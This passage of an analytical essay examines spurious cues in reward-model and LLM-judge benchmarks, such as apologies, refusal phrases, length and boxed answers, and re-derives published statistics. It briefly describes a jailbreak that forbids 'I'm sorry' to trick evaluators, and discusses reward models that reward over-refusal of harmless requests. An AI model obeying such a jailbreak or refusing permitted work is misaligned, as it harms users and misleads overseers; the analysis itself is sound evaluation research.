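which almost exactly matches the published value. Doubling the counts to 16 and two would leave the precision unchanged but raise the odds ratio to 27.1, so the true counts are probably eight and one.

An odds ratio based on nine responses is very uncertain, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 3 to about 200. The link is probably real, but the data can't support a figure nearly as precise as 25.5. The count also means that only about 6% of the chosen responses matched the pattern, so an apology is a reliable cue in this set but rarely appears. Openings with an apology or a refusal are much more common. By the same reasoning, they appear in about 46 chosen responses (a third of them) and 13 rejected ones.

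The 6% may be too low because the code may miss "sorry" when a comma follows it. Ravuru and Srivastava instruct GPT-4o to match single words by writing code that splits the text at spaces. In "I'm sorry, but I can't help", this produces "sorry," with the comma attached, which doesn't match "sorry". If the code for apologetic language works this way, it misses the most common form of apologetic refusal. But apologies may really be rare in these responses, which came from a range of recent models, since models often refuse without apologising.

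The figure of 161 needs even more care. In their main text, Ravuru and Srivastava give it as the odds ratio for "apologetic refusals", but in their full list it belongs to a narrower pattern, in which the prompt concerns personal information and the response contains a refusal phrase. No apology is required. A precision of 1.00 means that no rejected response matched, so the plain odds ratio would be infinite. The standard fix is to add 0.5 to each cell of the table, and with 22 chosen responses and no rejected ones this gives

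$$\frac{22.5/113.5}{0.5/405.5} \approx 161$$

The odds ratio therefore depends heavily on the 0.5. A single matching response on the rejected side would have cut the ratio to about 79.

This pattern is also the least suspicious of the seven. All four responses answer the same prompt, so the part about personal information can't separate the chosen response from the rejected ones. Only the refusal phrase can. Malik and colleagues selected the chosen response for not complying and the three rejected ones for complying, so the odds ratio in effect shows that responses selected as refusals contain refusals.

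### Refusal rates in training data

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are test sets, and a reward model can learn the link only from pairs it trains on. HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, is one of the best-known sources of such pairs and has 160,800 of them. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found refusals in about 72–73% of both its chosen and its rejected responses. They conclude that refusal alone introduces no strong bias. Politeness markers were also about equally common in both groups, and their correlation with being chosen was −0.007.

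Taken at face value, this suggests that the imbalance in the two benchmarks comes from how they were built and isn't a general property of preference data. But a refusal rate above 70% is surprisingly high for a dataset that includes many ordinary requests for help, and Oprea and Bâra don't define what counted as a refusal.

Oprea and Bâra probably counted whole conversations. Each HH-RLHF pair consists of two conversations that usually differ only in the final reply. Oprea and Bâra describe extracting that reply for their reward model, but the mean lengths they report, 956 and 940 characters, are long for single replies in this dataset and look more like those of whole conversations.

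In one sample pair, a user asks for pranks to play with a pen, and an earlier turn shared by both conversations contains "You can't actually do all of these". A search for "can't" would count both conversations as refusals, although neither final reply refuses. In another pair, the rejected reply says "I don't think I can do this for you exactly" and then suggests filling a classmate's locker with dog poop.

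Counting the text that both conversations share shrinks any real difference between the final replies. Suppose 65% of conversations have a refusal phrase in the shared part, and 23% of chosen and 20% of rejected final replies have one, whether or not the shared part does. Counting whole conversations would then give 73% and 72%, about what Oprea and Bâra found, and would shrink the gap from three points to one.

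Pooling different kinds of pairs can hide differences between them, even if the counts are correct. HH-RLHF has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part, which Vu and colleagues treat as separate tasks in FLAMe's training data. Annotators choosing the more helpful reply have reason to reject refusals, while those choosing the less harmful one have reason to prefer them. If both happen, the effects partly cancel when the parts are pooled, so the pooled count doesn't show how strongly refusals predict the label in the safety pairs.

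Oprea and Bâra also found that adding a refusal indicator to a reward model that already read the text raised its accuracy from 72% to 74%, while a toxicity score raised it to 78%. An indicator that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses predicts nothing on its own, so any gain has to come from combining it with other information, such as whether the request is dangerous. That would fit the idea that refusing is right for some prompts and wrong for others.

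However, the gain is hard to trust. Accuracy rose to 83% with all of the added features, but Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for test sets like this one at 60% to 70%, because annotators disagree about which reply is better. Simple features computed from the same text shouldn't lift a model that far above the ceiling, so something in the set-up may have revealed the labels to the model. The equal refusal rates don't depend on this experiment, but they aren't good evidence that refusals or apologies in HH-RLHF's final replies are balanced, because of how Oprea and Bâra seem to have counted refusals.

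### Is an apology spurious when refusing is right?

An argument that Ravuru and Srivastava make about reviews also supports treating these words as legitimate. They write that words like "superb" predict a positive label because reviewers use them to express the sentiment that the task measures. In language inference, by contrast, they say the number of words two sentences share has no logical connection with whether one follows from the other.

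By the same argument, "I can't help with that" is legitimate evidence in a safety pair, since the response is right because it declines. But Ravuru and Srivastava list refusal phrases among their spurious patterns for RewardBench 2. Their formal definition covers any feature that changes the probability of a label, which includes refusal phrases but would also include "superb".

The argument is harder to apply to "sorry", though it has some force. English speakers often decline by apologising, and "Sorry!" alone would be enough to refuse the request about the neighbour's car. A developer can also decide that a good refusal should include an apology, as OpenAI did in its rule-based rewards (covered in a later section). For that developer, the apology is part of what the reward model should measure.

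Most refusals are just as clear without an apology, and apologies also appear in responses that refuse nothing. In the HH-RLHF pair about pens, the chosen reply begins "No, sorry!" and then defends the pranks it has already suggested. A reward model that treats "sorry" as a sign of refusal will mistake replies like this for refusals, and it will score refusals without an apology too low.

Much of the disagreement is about whether "sorry" still predicts the label once we know whether the response refuses. If it doesn't, the word correlates with the label only because it tends to appear in refusals. A reward model could still learn to rely on the word, because it is easy to detect, but it would be using it as a proxy for refusal. If annotators prefer apologetic refusals to blunt ones even when both are appropriate, they may value the courtesy.

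Separating the effect of the apology from that of the refusal would require sorting the responses by whether they refuse before counting "sorry", which none of the three counts does. RewardBench has refusals among both the chosen and the rejected responses, so someone could compare how often its 490 correct refusals and its 250 incorrect ones apologise. But the prompts differ between the two groups, so this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the apology. RewardBench 2 allows almost no such comparison, because Malik and colleagues put the refusals on the chosen side. The cleanest data would come from people choosing between two refusals of the same harmful request that differ only in the apology.

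I think the apology is more clearly spurious when the aim is to judge safety, because courtesy doesn't make a refusal any safer. But the damage is hard to see in pairs where refusing is right. Suppose a reward model gives apologies a bonus of 1.6 points, the amount the crude model learned from the invented dataset. If the request is harmful and the refusal already scores higher, the bonus only widens the margin. If the request is harmless and the helpful answer is ahead by one point, the bonus puts the apologetic refusal ahead by 0.6, so the model rewards over-refusal.

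## Wording and answer format in maths pairs

In RewardBench's maths pairs, Vu and colleagues found the words "i", "can", "need", "to" and "find" predominantly in the rejected solutions. As with "sorry", they give no counts or significance test, so the strength of the link is unknown. The words combine into phrases like "I need to find", which language models often write at the start of a solution and textbooks usually leave out.

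Vu and colleagues do give figures for length, and maths has by far the largest imbalance of the five categories they measured:

| RewardBench category | Longer response is the chosen one | Most that "always pick the shorter" could get right |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Maths | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Coding | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| Safety | 41.9% | 58.1% |

The last column is an upper limit because some pairs may have two responses of equal length. This matters most for code, where a bug can be as small as a plus sign in place of a minus sign.

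Length may also explain part of the word list. If the rejected solutions were twice as long as the chosen ones and both used "to" at the same rate, two thirds of the occurrences of "to" would be in rejected solutions. Counts per hundred words would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for length, but Vu and colleagues don't report them. Length is a weaker explanation for "I", since a writer who avoids the first person would avoid it in long solutions too.

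RewardBench's reasoning score gives maths and code equal weight. Always picking the shorter response would score up to 79%, higher than 12 of the 20 models on Lambert and colleagues' first leaderboard. If ties reduce the rule to chance on code, it would score 72%. That is just below all 20 models, so a rule that ignores the mathematics would still nearly match some of the best open reward models of 2024.

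### Human solutions against machine errors

The likely cause is that Lambert and colleagues paired human-written reference solutions with wrong solutions from a fine-tuned GPT-4, so the correct solution in all 447 pairs is also the human-written one. The problems and reference solutions come from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the wrong solutions come from a dataset called PRM800K.

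In an invented pair of this kind, the prompt asks for the sum of the first 20 positive even numbers. The chosen solution is "$2+4+\dots+40 = 20 \cdot 21 = \boxed{420}$." The rejected one is "I need to find the sum of the first 20 positive even numbers. I can use the formula $n^2$, so I get $20^2 = 400$. # Answer 400". The rejected solution is wrong because $n^2$ is the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers. It is also longer, written in the first person and formatted differently, and a reward model can pick the right response from any one of these three differences alone.

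We could test whether a reward model responds to correctness or style by swapping the styles of the two solutions. The wrong solution would become "$2+4+\dots+40 = 20^2 = \boxed{400}$", and the right one would begin "I need to find the sum" and end with 420. A model that judges correctness would prefer the wordy solution, and a model that favours the reference style would prefer the terse one. RewardBench has no pairs like this, because its correct maths solutions are all human-written and its wrong ones are all machine-written. Either kind of model could therefore score highly on its maths pairs.

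A high score on these pairs doesn't show that a reward model checked the mathematics, even if the length imbalance makes the test harder. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between a response's length and its reward, and a model that generally scores long responses higher would start at a disadvantage. It could overcome that disadvantage by checking the mathematics, but also by learning that terse, typeset solutions tend to be right.

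The same confound can get into training data. Vu and colleagues trained their own judges on maths pairs from PRM800K. Some pairs set a human solution against a wrong machine one, and in others a language model wrote both. Adding the machine-only pairs wouldn't change what a crude model that only recognises human style learns. The bonus it gives that style depends only on pairs with one human and one machine solution, and in all of those the human solution is right. To learn that the style can mislead, the model would need some pairs with a wrong human solution and a correct machine one. A real model does benefit from the machine-only pairs, because it has to learn to tell right from wrong there without relying on human style.

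### Boxes and answer markers

The box in the invented pair is based on a real difference in format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* that the chosen solutions in RewardBench often put the final result inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". They credit the observation to the 2025 paper on reWordBench, a benchmark of rewritten inputs, and don't say how many pairs it applies to.

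The difference in answer markers is easier to remove than the other differences. A short script could give every solution the same marker, whereas removing the narration from a machine-written solution means rewriting it.

Wu and colleagues add that the format makes RewardBench more favourable to reward models trained on preference data generated by GPT-4. They don't test this, and it isn't obvious. GPT-4 wrote the rejected solutions, so a reward model that had learned to favour GPT-4's wording should do worse on these pairs. The claim could still be true if the GPT-4 answers in that training data usually had boxes and the reward model learned to favour the box itself. Only tests that change the answer format can show whether a model relies on it, and the next section covers these tests.

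### RewardMATH

Kim, Kang and colleagues released RewardMATH in 2024 to reduce the difference in style. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training language models and reward models for maths, compares RewardMATH with RewardBench. Both take their problems from MATH500, a subset of MATH, so harder problems can't explain a difference in scores, but the solutions differ. In RewardMATH, the correct solution is GPT-4's rewrite of the human one, and it is compared with nine wrong solutions generated by language models.

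Kim and colleagues noticed that human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones. According to *AceMath*, this may partly explain why accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs rose above 95%. On RewardMATH, most reward models scored only about 30% or less.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. With one wrong answer, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and with nine it is right 10% of the time. To separate the effect of the extra answers from everything else, suppose a model's scores for wrong solutions follow a bell curve, and its scores for correct ones follow the same curve moved up by $d$ standard deviations. The chances of ranking the correct solution above one wrong solution, and above all nine, are then

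$$P_{1} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_{9} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(z)\,\Phi(z+d)^{9}\,dz$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of it that lies below $z$. An accuracy of 95% on single pairs requires $d \approx 2.33$, and the same model would beat all nine wrong solutions 77% of the time. (If the nine comparisons were completely unrelated, the figure would be $0.95^9$, or 63%.) The extra alternatives alone should therefore cost such a model about 20 or 30 points. They can't explain a drop to 30%.

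In reverse, the same calculation converts a score of 30% against nine wrong solutions to $d \approx 0.87$, or about 73% on single pairs. On a common scale, accuracy therefore fell from 95% to roughly 73%, which is still a large drop but much smaller than the raw drop from 95% to 30%.

Style probably accounts for part of the remaining drop, but Kim and colleagues changed the wrong solutions as well as the correct one, and some of the new errors may be harder to spot than those in RewardBench. A cleaner comparison would keep each wrong solution from RewardBench and replace only the human solution with GPT-4's rewrite, so that any fall in accuracy would come from the rewriting.

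The correct and wrong solutions in RewardMATH also differ in which models wrote them. GPT-4 rewrote every correct solution, while the wrong ones came from a range of models, so a reward model trained on the set could learn to recognise GPT-4's rewrites. The small models that Razin and colleagues trained on RewardMATH reached about 97% on held-out pairs, far above the 73% estimated here for models that hadn't trained on it. Training may have made them better at finding errors or at recognising the rewrites.

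A reward model that had learned only to prefer GPT-4's wording would do badly on RewardBench's maths pairs, because GPT-4 wrote the wrong solutions there. The scalar models scored 98.8%, so that preference can't be all they learned. They could still have relied on a feature that the correct solutions in both sets share, such as a boxed answer that GPT-4 kept when it rewrote the solution. The implicit reward models scored close to chance on the same pairs, which would be consistent with their relying much more on wording that differs between the two sets.

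There is some evidence that RewardMATH tracks mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) used eight open language models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families as evaluators and found a correlation of 0.83 between their RewardMATH accuracy and their own scores on the MATH test set. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97. Both tests also use MATH problems, so a model that had already seen those problems would have an advantage on both. The paper presents the result as a sign that a strong language model can act as a reward model without further training. The correlation is evidence that mathematical skill helps on RewardMATH, but not that reward models trained on preference pairs use that skill.

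### Maths responses in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues avoided the contrast between human and machine writing by having language models write all the maths responses in RewardBench 2. They collected 183 questions from real users, ranging from middle-school geometry to college-level calculus and chemistry. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several from the Llama and Qwen families, each answered every question five times.

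Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the eight models, graded each response against the most common answer. Malik and colleagues then selected one correct and three wrong responses per question and checked them all by hand. A boxed answer can appear in a correct or a wrong response. In the published example, about a triangle whose largest angle is 80°, two wrong responses call the triangle obtuse, one with the word in a box and the other in plain text.

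*UNMASK*'s automated search found four surface patterns that predict the label in the benchmark's maths responses, compared with 61 in the safety responses and 163 in those that test whether an answer stays on topic. This is partly because there are fewer maths questions, and the search needs enough examples to detect a weak link. But none of the four patterns concerns length, and a length cue as strong as the one in RewardBench should have been easy to find. The length imbalance in RewardBench therefore probably reflects who wrote the solutions rather than a general tendency for correct ones to be shorter.

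As with the safety patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava give no counts. Those in the last two columns are inferred, this time from about 55 correct and 165 wrong responses held back for checking, and they reproduce all the published figures:

| Pattern, each predicting the chosen response | Odds ratio | Precision | Correct responses with it | Wrong responses with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me help you solve this step by step" | 22.7 | 0.86 | 12 | 2 |
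| "Step by step" | 3.75 | 0.50 | 15 | 15 |
| Mismatched parentheses | 3.34 | 0.48 | 13 | 14 |
| Square brackets | 2.19 | 0.35 | 26 | 48 |

Responses containing "step by step" are correct 50% of the time, twice the base rate of 25%. Those containing square brackets are correct only 35% of the time. The brackets may just reflect typesetting, since LaTeX uses them to mark displayed formulas.

The odds ratio of 22.7 is based on 14 responses, and its 95% interval is about 5 to 105. Even so, the opener would be a useful shortcut, because picking the response that contained it, and guessing when none did, would give the right answer about 40% of the time instead of 25%.

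The phrase "step by step" seems to be associated with correct answers only when it is part of the full opener. Code that looks for the phrase should also match the opener, so the 14 responses with the opener are presumably among the 30 with the phrase. Removing them leaves three correct responses and 13 wrong ones, or 19% correct, which is slightly below the base rate.

A sentence that specific is more likely to be a habit of one or two models than a sign of careful reasoning. Suppose one of the eight models always opens with it and gets 95% of its answers right, while the other seven never use it and get 50% right. Each model answers each question five times, so a question has on average 22.25 correct answers, of which 4.75 have the opener, and 17.75 wrong answers, of which 0.25 have it. The opener would then appear in 21% of correct answers and 1.4% of wrong ones, close to the 22% and 1.2%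 from the inferred counts. These accuracies are invented, and other combinations would fit as well, but they show that the opener could predict correctness just because a stronger model uses it. Malik and colleagues know which model wrote each response, so they could test this by counting the opener separately for each model.

Malik and colleagues confirmed by hand that the chosen responses in the maths set are correct. A didactic opener is more common in these responses than in the rejected ones, but Ravuru and Srivastava go too far in saying that the set "rewards a didactic opener over correctness", because they didn't run a reward model on the responses.

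First-person narration thus goes with wrong answers in RewardBench and, at least in the form of this opener, with correct ones in RewardBench 2. All the narration in RewardBench comes from a model whose wrong answers Lambert and colleagues selected, while the narration in RewardBench 2 probably comes from a model that was right more often than the other models. A reward model that favoured such narration would score lower on RewardBench and higher on RewardBench 2 without getting any better or worse at checking calculations.

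A reward model can learn to favour or penalise a strong chat model's phrases, depending on where the training pairs come from. It may learn to favour them if the strong model wrote the chosen solutions and a weaker model wrote the rejected ones, but to penalise them if the chosen solutions come from a textbook and the rejected ones are the strong model's incorrect solutions.

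## Tests that change the wording of a response

An edit test is the most direct way to check whether an evaluator relies on a word such as "sorry". If the evaluator's verdict changes when only an apology is added or removed, the apology caused the change.

The meaning of the result depends on which response the researcher edits. Suppose a reward model gives a cue a bonus of $b$ points, and the chosen response is ahead by a margin of $m$ when neither response has the cue. Adding the cue to the rejected response cuts the margin to $m - b$, so the model ranks the pair wrongly if $b$ is larger than $m$. Adding it to both responses leaves the margin at $m$. If the chosen response has the cue from the start, the margin is $m + b$, and moving the cue to the rejected response lowers it by $2b$. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, and making the same edit to both responses can still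 change their order. That shows the model is unstable, but not that it favours the cue.

Changing the wording of a response works as a test only if the edit does not change the correct verdict, which is hard to guarantee. A paraphrase that turns "this may be the right dose" into "this is the right dose" removes a hedge. A summary of a wrong maths solution may leave out the wrong step. *UNMASK* has a second language model relabel each edited example for this reason. Inserting a fixed sentence avoids these risks, but the meaning of that sentence may also affect the correct verdict.

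### An apology in front of the same response

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges from five model families on safety. Specialists in safety annotation wrote 576 prompts, and five language models generated the responses, which formed 2,303 pairs. Human annotators labelled the safer response in each pair. Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, and the rest cover other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

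The edit adds "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a response and changes nothing else. In the published example, the prompt is a request for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the edited response is the refusal followed by the tweets.

The tie test pairs each response with its own edited version. The judge can choose either one or call a tie, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count a tie as correct. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chose the edited version minus the percentage in which it chose the original. A judge that chose the edited version 70% of the time, the original 20% and a tie 10% would score +50. A judge that always called a tie would score 0, but so would one that never called a tie and chose each version half the time.

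The win-rate test is closer to how developers use judges. It starts with pairs of responses from two different models and records how often the judge prefers each model. It then adds the apology to every response from one model and measures how much that model's win rate changes. The result is the average of the changes from editing each model in turn. Both tests present each pair to the judges in both orders.

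| Judge | Tie test: net preference for the apology | Win-rate shift (points) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | 68% |
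| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the apology in the tie test, and nine shifted up or down by more than 2 points in the win-rate test. Random variation can't explain the larger shifts, because when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the original judgements, no judge's overall win rate moved by more than 0.6 points, even though GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its individual votes.

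The win-rate shifts are much smaller because the two responses differ in substance, and the apology matters only when it outweighs that difference. It also can't help a response that would have won without it. Even so, a shift of 15 points would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 65% without making its answers any less harmful.

The distortion would usually be smaller in practice, because the test adds an apology to every response from one model. If one model apologised 30 percentage points more often than another, and the effect were the same for each response, GPT-4 Turbo's shift would be about 4.5 points, which could still reverse the order of two similar models.

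Other phrases that often accompany refusals had little effect on these judges. Ending a response with "Is there anything else I can help you with?" moved win rates by 2 points at most, much less than the opening sentence did. A made-up citation usually counted against a response. The order of the responses mattered more than any wording in the win-rate test, with shifts of up to 29 points.

Across the 11 judges, agreement with people has a correlation of only about 0.15 with the size of the win-rate shift, so it is a poor guide to which judges are least affected by the apology. Command R Plus was the steadiest judge but shared the lowest agreement, 62%. Part of the disagreement comes from differing instructions, since annotators could use quality to separate equally safe responses, while the judges considered only safety. An edit test also needs to be paired with an accuracy score, because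 a judge that always answered "tie" would pass both tests but be useless.

### Is a refusal followed by the answer any safer?

The tie test assumes that the two versions are equally safe. This is reasonable because both contain the same harmful text. Anyone who wants the chemtrail tweets can copy them without the first sentence. Similarly, putting an apology before instructions for a weapon wouldn't make them harder to follow.

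But the added sentence refuses as well as apologises, and a reader could take it as a sign that something is wrong with the request. That might help a little if the danger is that the reader believes a falsehood. If so, the edited version is very slightly safer, and a judge with no room to explain would be right to choose it every time. The tie test can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, so GPT-4 Turbo's +97 shows that it consistently preferred the edited version, but not that it gave the apology much weight.

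The edit could also make a response worse. A chatbot that says it can't answer and then answers anyway contradicts itself, which might be why Command R marked these responses down. Software that detects refusals by their opening words would also let the harmful text through. When the original response was good, such as an explanation of why chemtrails aren't real, putting a refusal in front of it only confuses the reader.

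Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant have human labels only for the original pairs, so they cannot compare the judges' verdicts on the edited pairs with human ones. The win-rate test depends less on the assumption of a tie, since a slight preference should decide only close pairs. A shift of 15 points therefore means either that many pairs were close or that the apology strongly influenced the judges.

Pairs in which people found one response clearly safer would help to settle this. If adding "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" made a harmful answer beat a plain refusal, the judge would be wrong on any reasonable view of safety. Some of the 2,303 pairs must be of this kind, but the published shifts don't separate them from the rest.

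The edit also doesn't show whether the judges responded to the apology or to the refusal. Shorter sentences could test each separately, such as "I'm sorry about the wait" for the apology and "As a chatbot I cannot respond to this" for the refusal. If only the refusal changed the verdicts, the apology bias would be better described as a refusal bias.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that judges often rely more on statistical correlations than on the concept of safety. That is plausible for the judges whose win rates shifted by double digits. But all 11 judges were released by July 2024, and judges in use in 2026 may behave quite differently. The 11 are also prompted language models, not scalar reward models, so their preferences aren't evidence of what a reward model learns from safety pairs.

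### Panels of judges

The same cue can bias different judges in opposite directions, so a majority vote might cancel the biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels. One had the larger model from each family, another had the smaller models, and the third had Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They picked the models in the third panel for their robustness or their agreement with people, and because Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B had opposite position biases of similar size.

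The hand-picked panel was the most robust of the three in both tests and agreed with people 70% of the time, one point below the best single judge. It remained sensitive to position and to apologies, and the table shows why for apologies. In the tie test, Llama 3 70B chose the edited version in at least 66% of comparisons and Claude 3 Sonnet in at least 46%, so both must have chosen it in at least 12%, where Command R Plus couldn't outvote them.

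A panel balanced for apologies would need a judge biased against them, and Command R was the only clear example. The balance would also be fragile, because it would depend on opposing biases of about the same size. The hand-picked panel did best in the tests, but its advantage might not carry over to other tests, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose its members using results from the same ones.

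### Swapping the answer format in maths pairs

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on pairs from RewardBench, altered in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. Some changes are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and text translated into Spanish and back. The rest target code, maths or safety.

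The tests covered seven scalar reward models and three language models trained as judges, all among the best on RewardBench in December 2024. The changes affected models of every type and size tested. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues say that in every maths pair in RewardBench, the correct solution has a boxed answer and the wrong one has a "# Answer" heading. For their test, they swapped the two formats.

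| Evaluator | Original format | Formats swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 95% | 73% |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B | 91% | 71% |
| GRM 3B | 93% | 80% |
| URM 8B | 98% | 91% |
| GRM 8B | 91% | 86% |
| QRM 8B | 55% | 53% |
| InternLM2 20B | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B (judge) | 95% | 80% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B (judge) | 97% | 83% |
| Self-taught evaluator 70B (judge) | 84% | 79% |

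This is direct evidence that some reward models use the format of the answer. For Skywork's 8B scalar model, the swap must have reversed the model's preference in at least 22% of the pairs. But the model didn't rely on format alone, or its accuracy would have fallen to around 5%.

The remaining 73% doesn't show that the model checks calculations, because the correct solution is still the terse, human-written one and the wrong one still has a language model's first-person narration. InternLM2 could likewise be ignoring the box and relying on length. The swap also turns a helpful cue into a misleading one, when giving both solutions the same format would be enough to show how well each model does without the cue.

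### Separating style from correctness

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, controls for more of the style. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each maths question several times, then kept one correct solution and one wrong one. GPT-4o also rewrote both in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings. The correct and wrong solutions are nearly the same length in each style, averaging 319 and 321 tokens in the concise style and 720 each in the most elaborate one.

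Pairing three versions of the correct solution with three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which both solutions have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct solution is more elaborate, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong solution is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three measures. One that always preferred the more elaborate solution, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard.

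Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, with these results for five of them on maths:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| GRM 8B | 83.7% | 62.4% | 30.2% |
| URM 8B | 79.0% | 64.4% | 42.0% |
| InternLM2 20B | 64.9% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena data | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% |

The Tulu model's choices depend almost entirely on style. Skywork's model does somewhat better than chance when the styles match, but it usually scores the wrong solution higher when that solution is the more elaborate one. InternLM2's accuracy hardly depends on style, and it is also the model whose accuracy didn't fall when Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats. Skywork's model did badly in both tests, although Wu and colleagues used a slightly later version. The two tests don't always give similar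 results, since GRM's 8B model lost only about 5 points in the format swap but depended heavily on style here.

In normal scoring, InternLM2 got 94% of RewardBench's maths pairs right, but only 68% of pairs in which GPT-4o had written both solutions in the same style. RewardBench's pairs contrast human and machine writing, which could explain much of the difference, though GPT-4o's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

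These tests change the length and layout of solutions rather than particular words. They also rely on GPT-4o to shorten and reformat solutions without fixing errors or adding new ones. A few bad rewrites wouldn't produce a gap as wide as Skywork's, but they could affect small differences between models.

Liu and colleagues also compared scalar reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO models trained on the same data. The implicit rewards had higher average accuracy on all four training datasets, by 2 to 5 points, with most of the advantage coming from chat. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, implicit rewards did much worse on unfamiliar maths pairs. The two results are compatible, because both types of Tulu model in the comparison by Liu and colleagues scored close to chance on maths, between 48% and 54%.

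The benchmark's best-known result is that a leading reward model from Skywork does worse than chance when style favours the wrong response, with an average "hard accuracy" of 46.6%. That average combines 28% to 34% on chat, maths and code with 93% on safety. The models tested date from 2024, and the figures are now useful mainly as evidence that a model could score highly on RewardBench and still depend strongly on style.

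### Edits to safety pairs

For harmless prompts that sound alarming, GPT-4o wrote both the helpful answer and the refusal, for which it was told to be over-cautious. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal, but an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. The harmful-prompt half therefore still has the difference between sources that weakens RewardBench's safety pairs.

| Reward model | Harmful prompts: easy / normal / hard | Harmless prompts: easy / normal / hard |
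|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 98.9% / 98.8% / 97.2% | 96.4% / 93.4% / 89.6% |
| InternLM2 20B | 98.8% / 98.5% / 95.4% | 94.7% / 78.3% / 53.5% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena data | 87.1% / 45.5% / 8.3% | 89.6% / 76.9% / 31.4% |

The two stronger models almost always preferred the refusal of a harmful prompt, whatever the refusal's style. On harmless prompts, InternLM2 preferred a more elaborate refusal to a simpler helpful answer nearly half of the time, so its resistance to style in maths didn't extend to these prompts.

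The rewriting seems to have changed the apologies as well as the length. In both safety examples that Liu and colleagues publish, the detailed refusals open with "I'm sorry" and the concise one doesn't. One concise refusal is just "I'm not able to engage in that discussion". If this is typical, many of the hard comparisons for harmful prompts set a short refusal with no apology against a longer harmful answer. Skywork's model scored the refusal higher in 97% of the hard comparisons, so it can't have needed the word "sorry" to do so.

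The same pattern makes InternLM2's errors on harmless prompts harder to interpret. The more elaborate refusals are both longer and more apologetic, so the model could be responding to either feature. A version of the benchmark with short apologetic refusals and long blunt ones would separate the effects of length and apology.

Wu and colleagues also edited safety pairs, but the changes they designed for safety alter the prompt. They wrapped harmful requests in four "jailbreaks", texts meant to trick a chatbot into complying. One, which forbids any answer containing "I'm sorry", cut InternLM2's accuracy from 87% to 32% and the Self-taught evaluator's from 91% to 8%, while the accuracy of Skywork's 8B scalar model fell only from 91% to 90%. An evaluator that treats the jailbreak as a legitimate instruction will mark the refusal down for disobeying it. The test therefore measures which instructions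 an evaluator accepts, and reveals little about how it responds to apologies. These tests also leave out harmless prompts, so a model that always preferred refusals would pass them all.

Their paraphrases are more relevant because they reword the responses as well as the prompts. They used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase everything outside maths and code. Accuracy fell from 91% to 75% for Skywork's 8B scalar model and from 88% to 80% for InternLM2 20B. Ma and colleagues found almost no change when they paraphrased the pairs in their own benchmark, even for the same InternLM2 model. But that model scored only about 60% on the original pairs, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

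In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 11.8 points on safety pairs, compared with 5.0 on ordinary chat. The model may rely on the wording of stock refusals, which paraphrasing changes. The larger drop could also come from Llama 3, which wrote the paraphrases and has its own safety training. If it refused to paraphrase a harmful answer, or toned it down, the rejected response would no longer be clearly worse, and a fall in accuracy would not indicate a flaw in the reward model. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand only on a small scale.

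### Training on paraphrases

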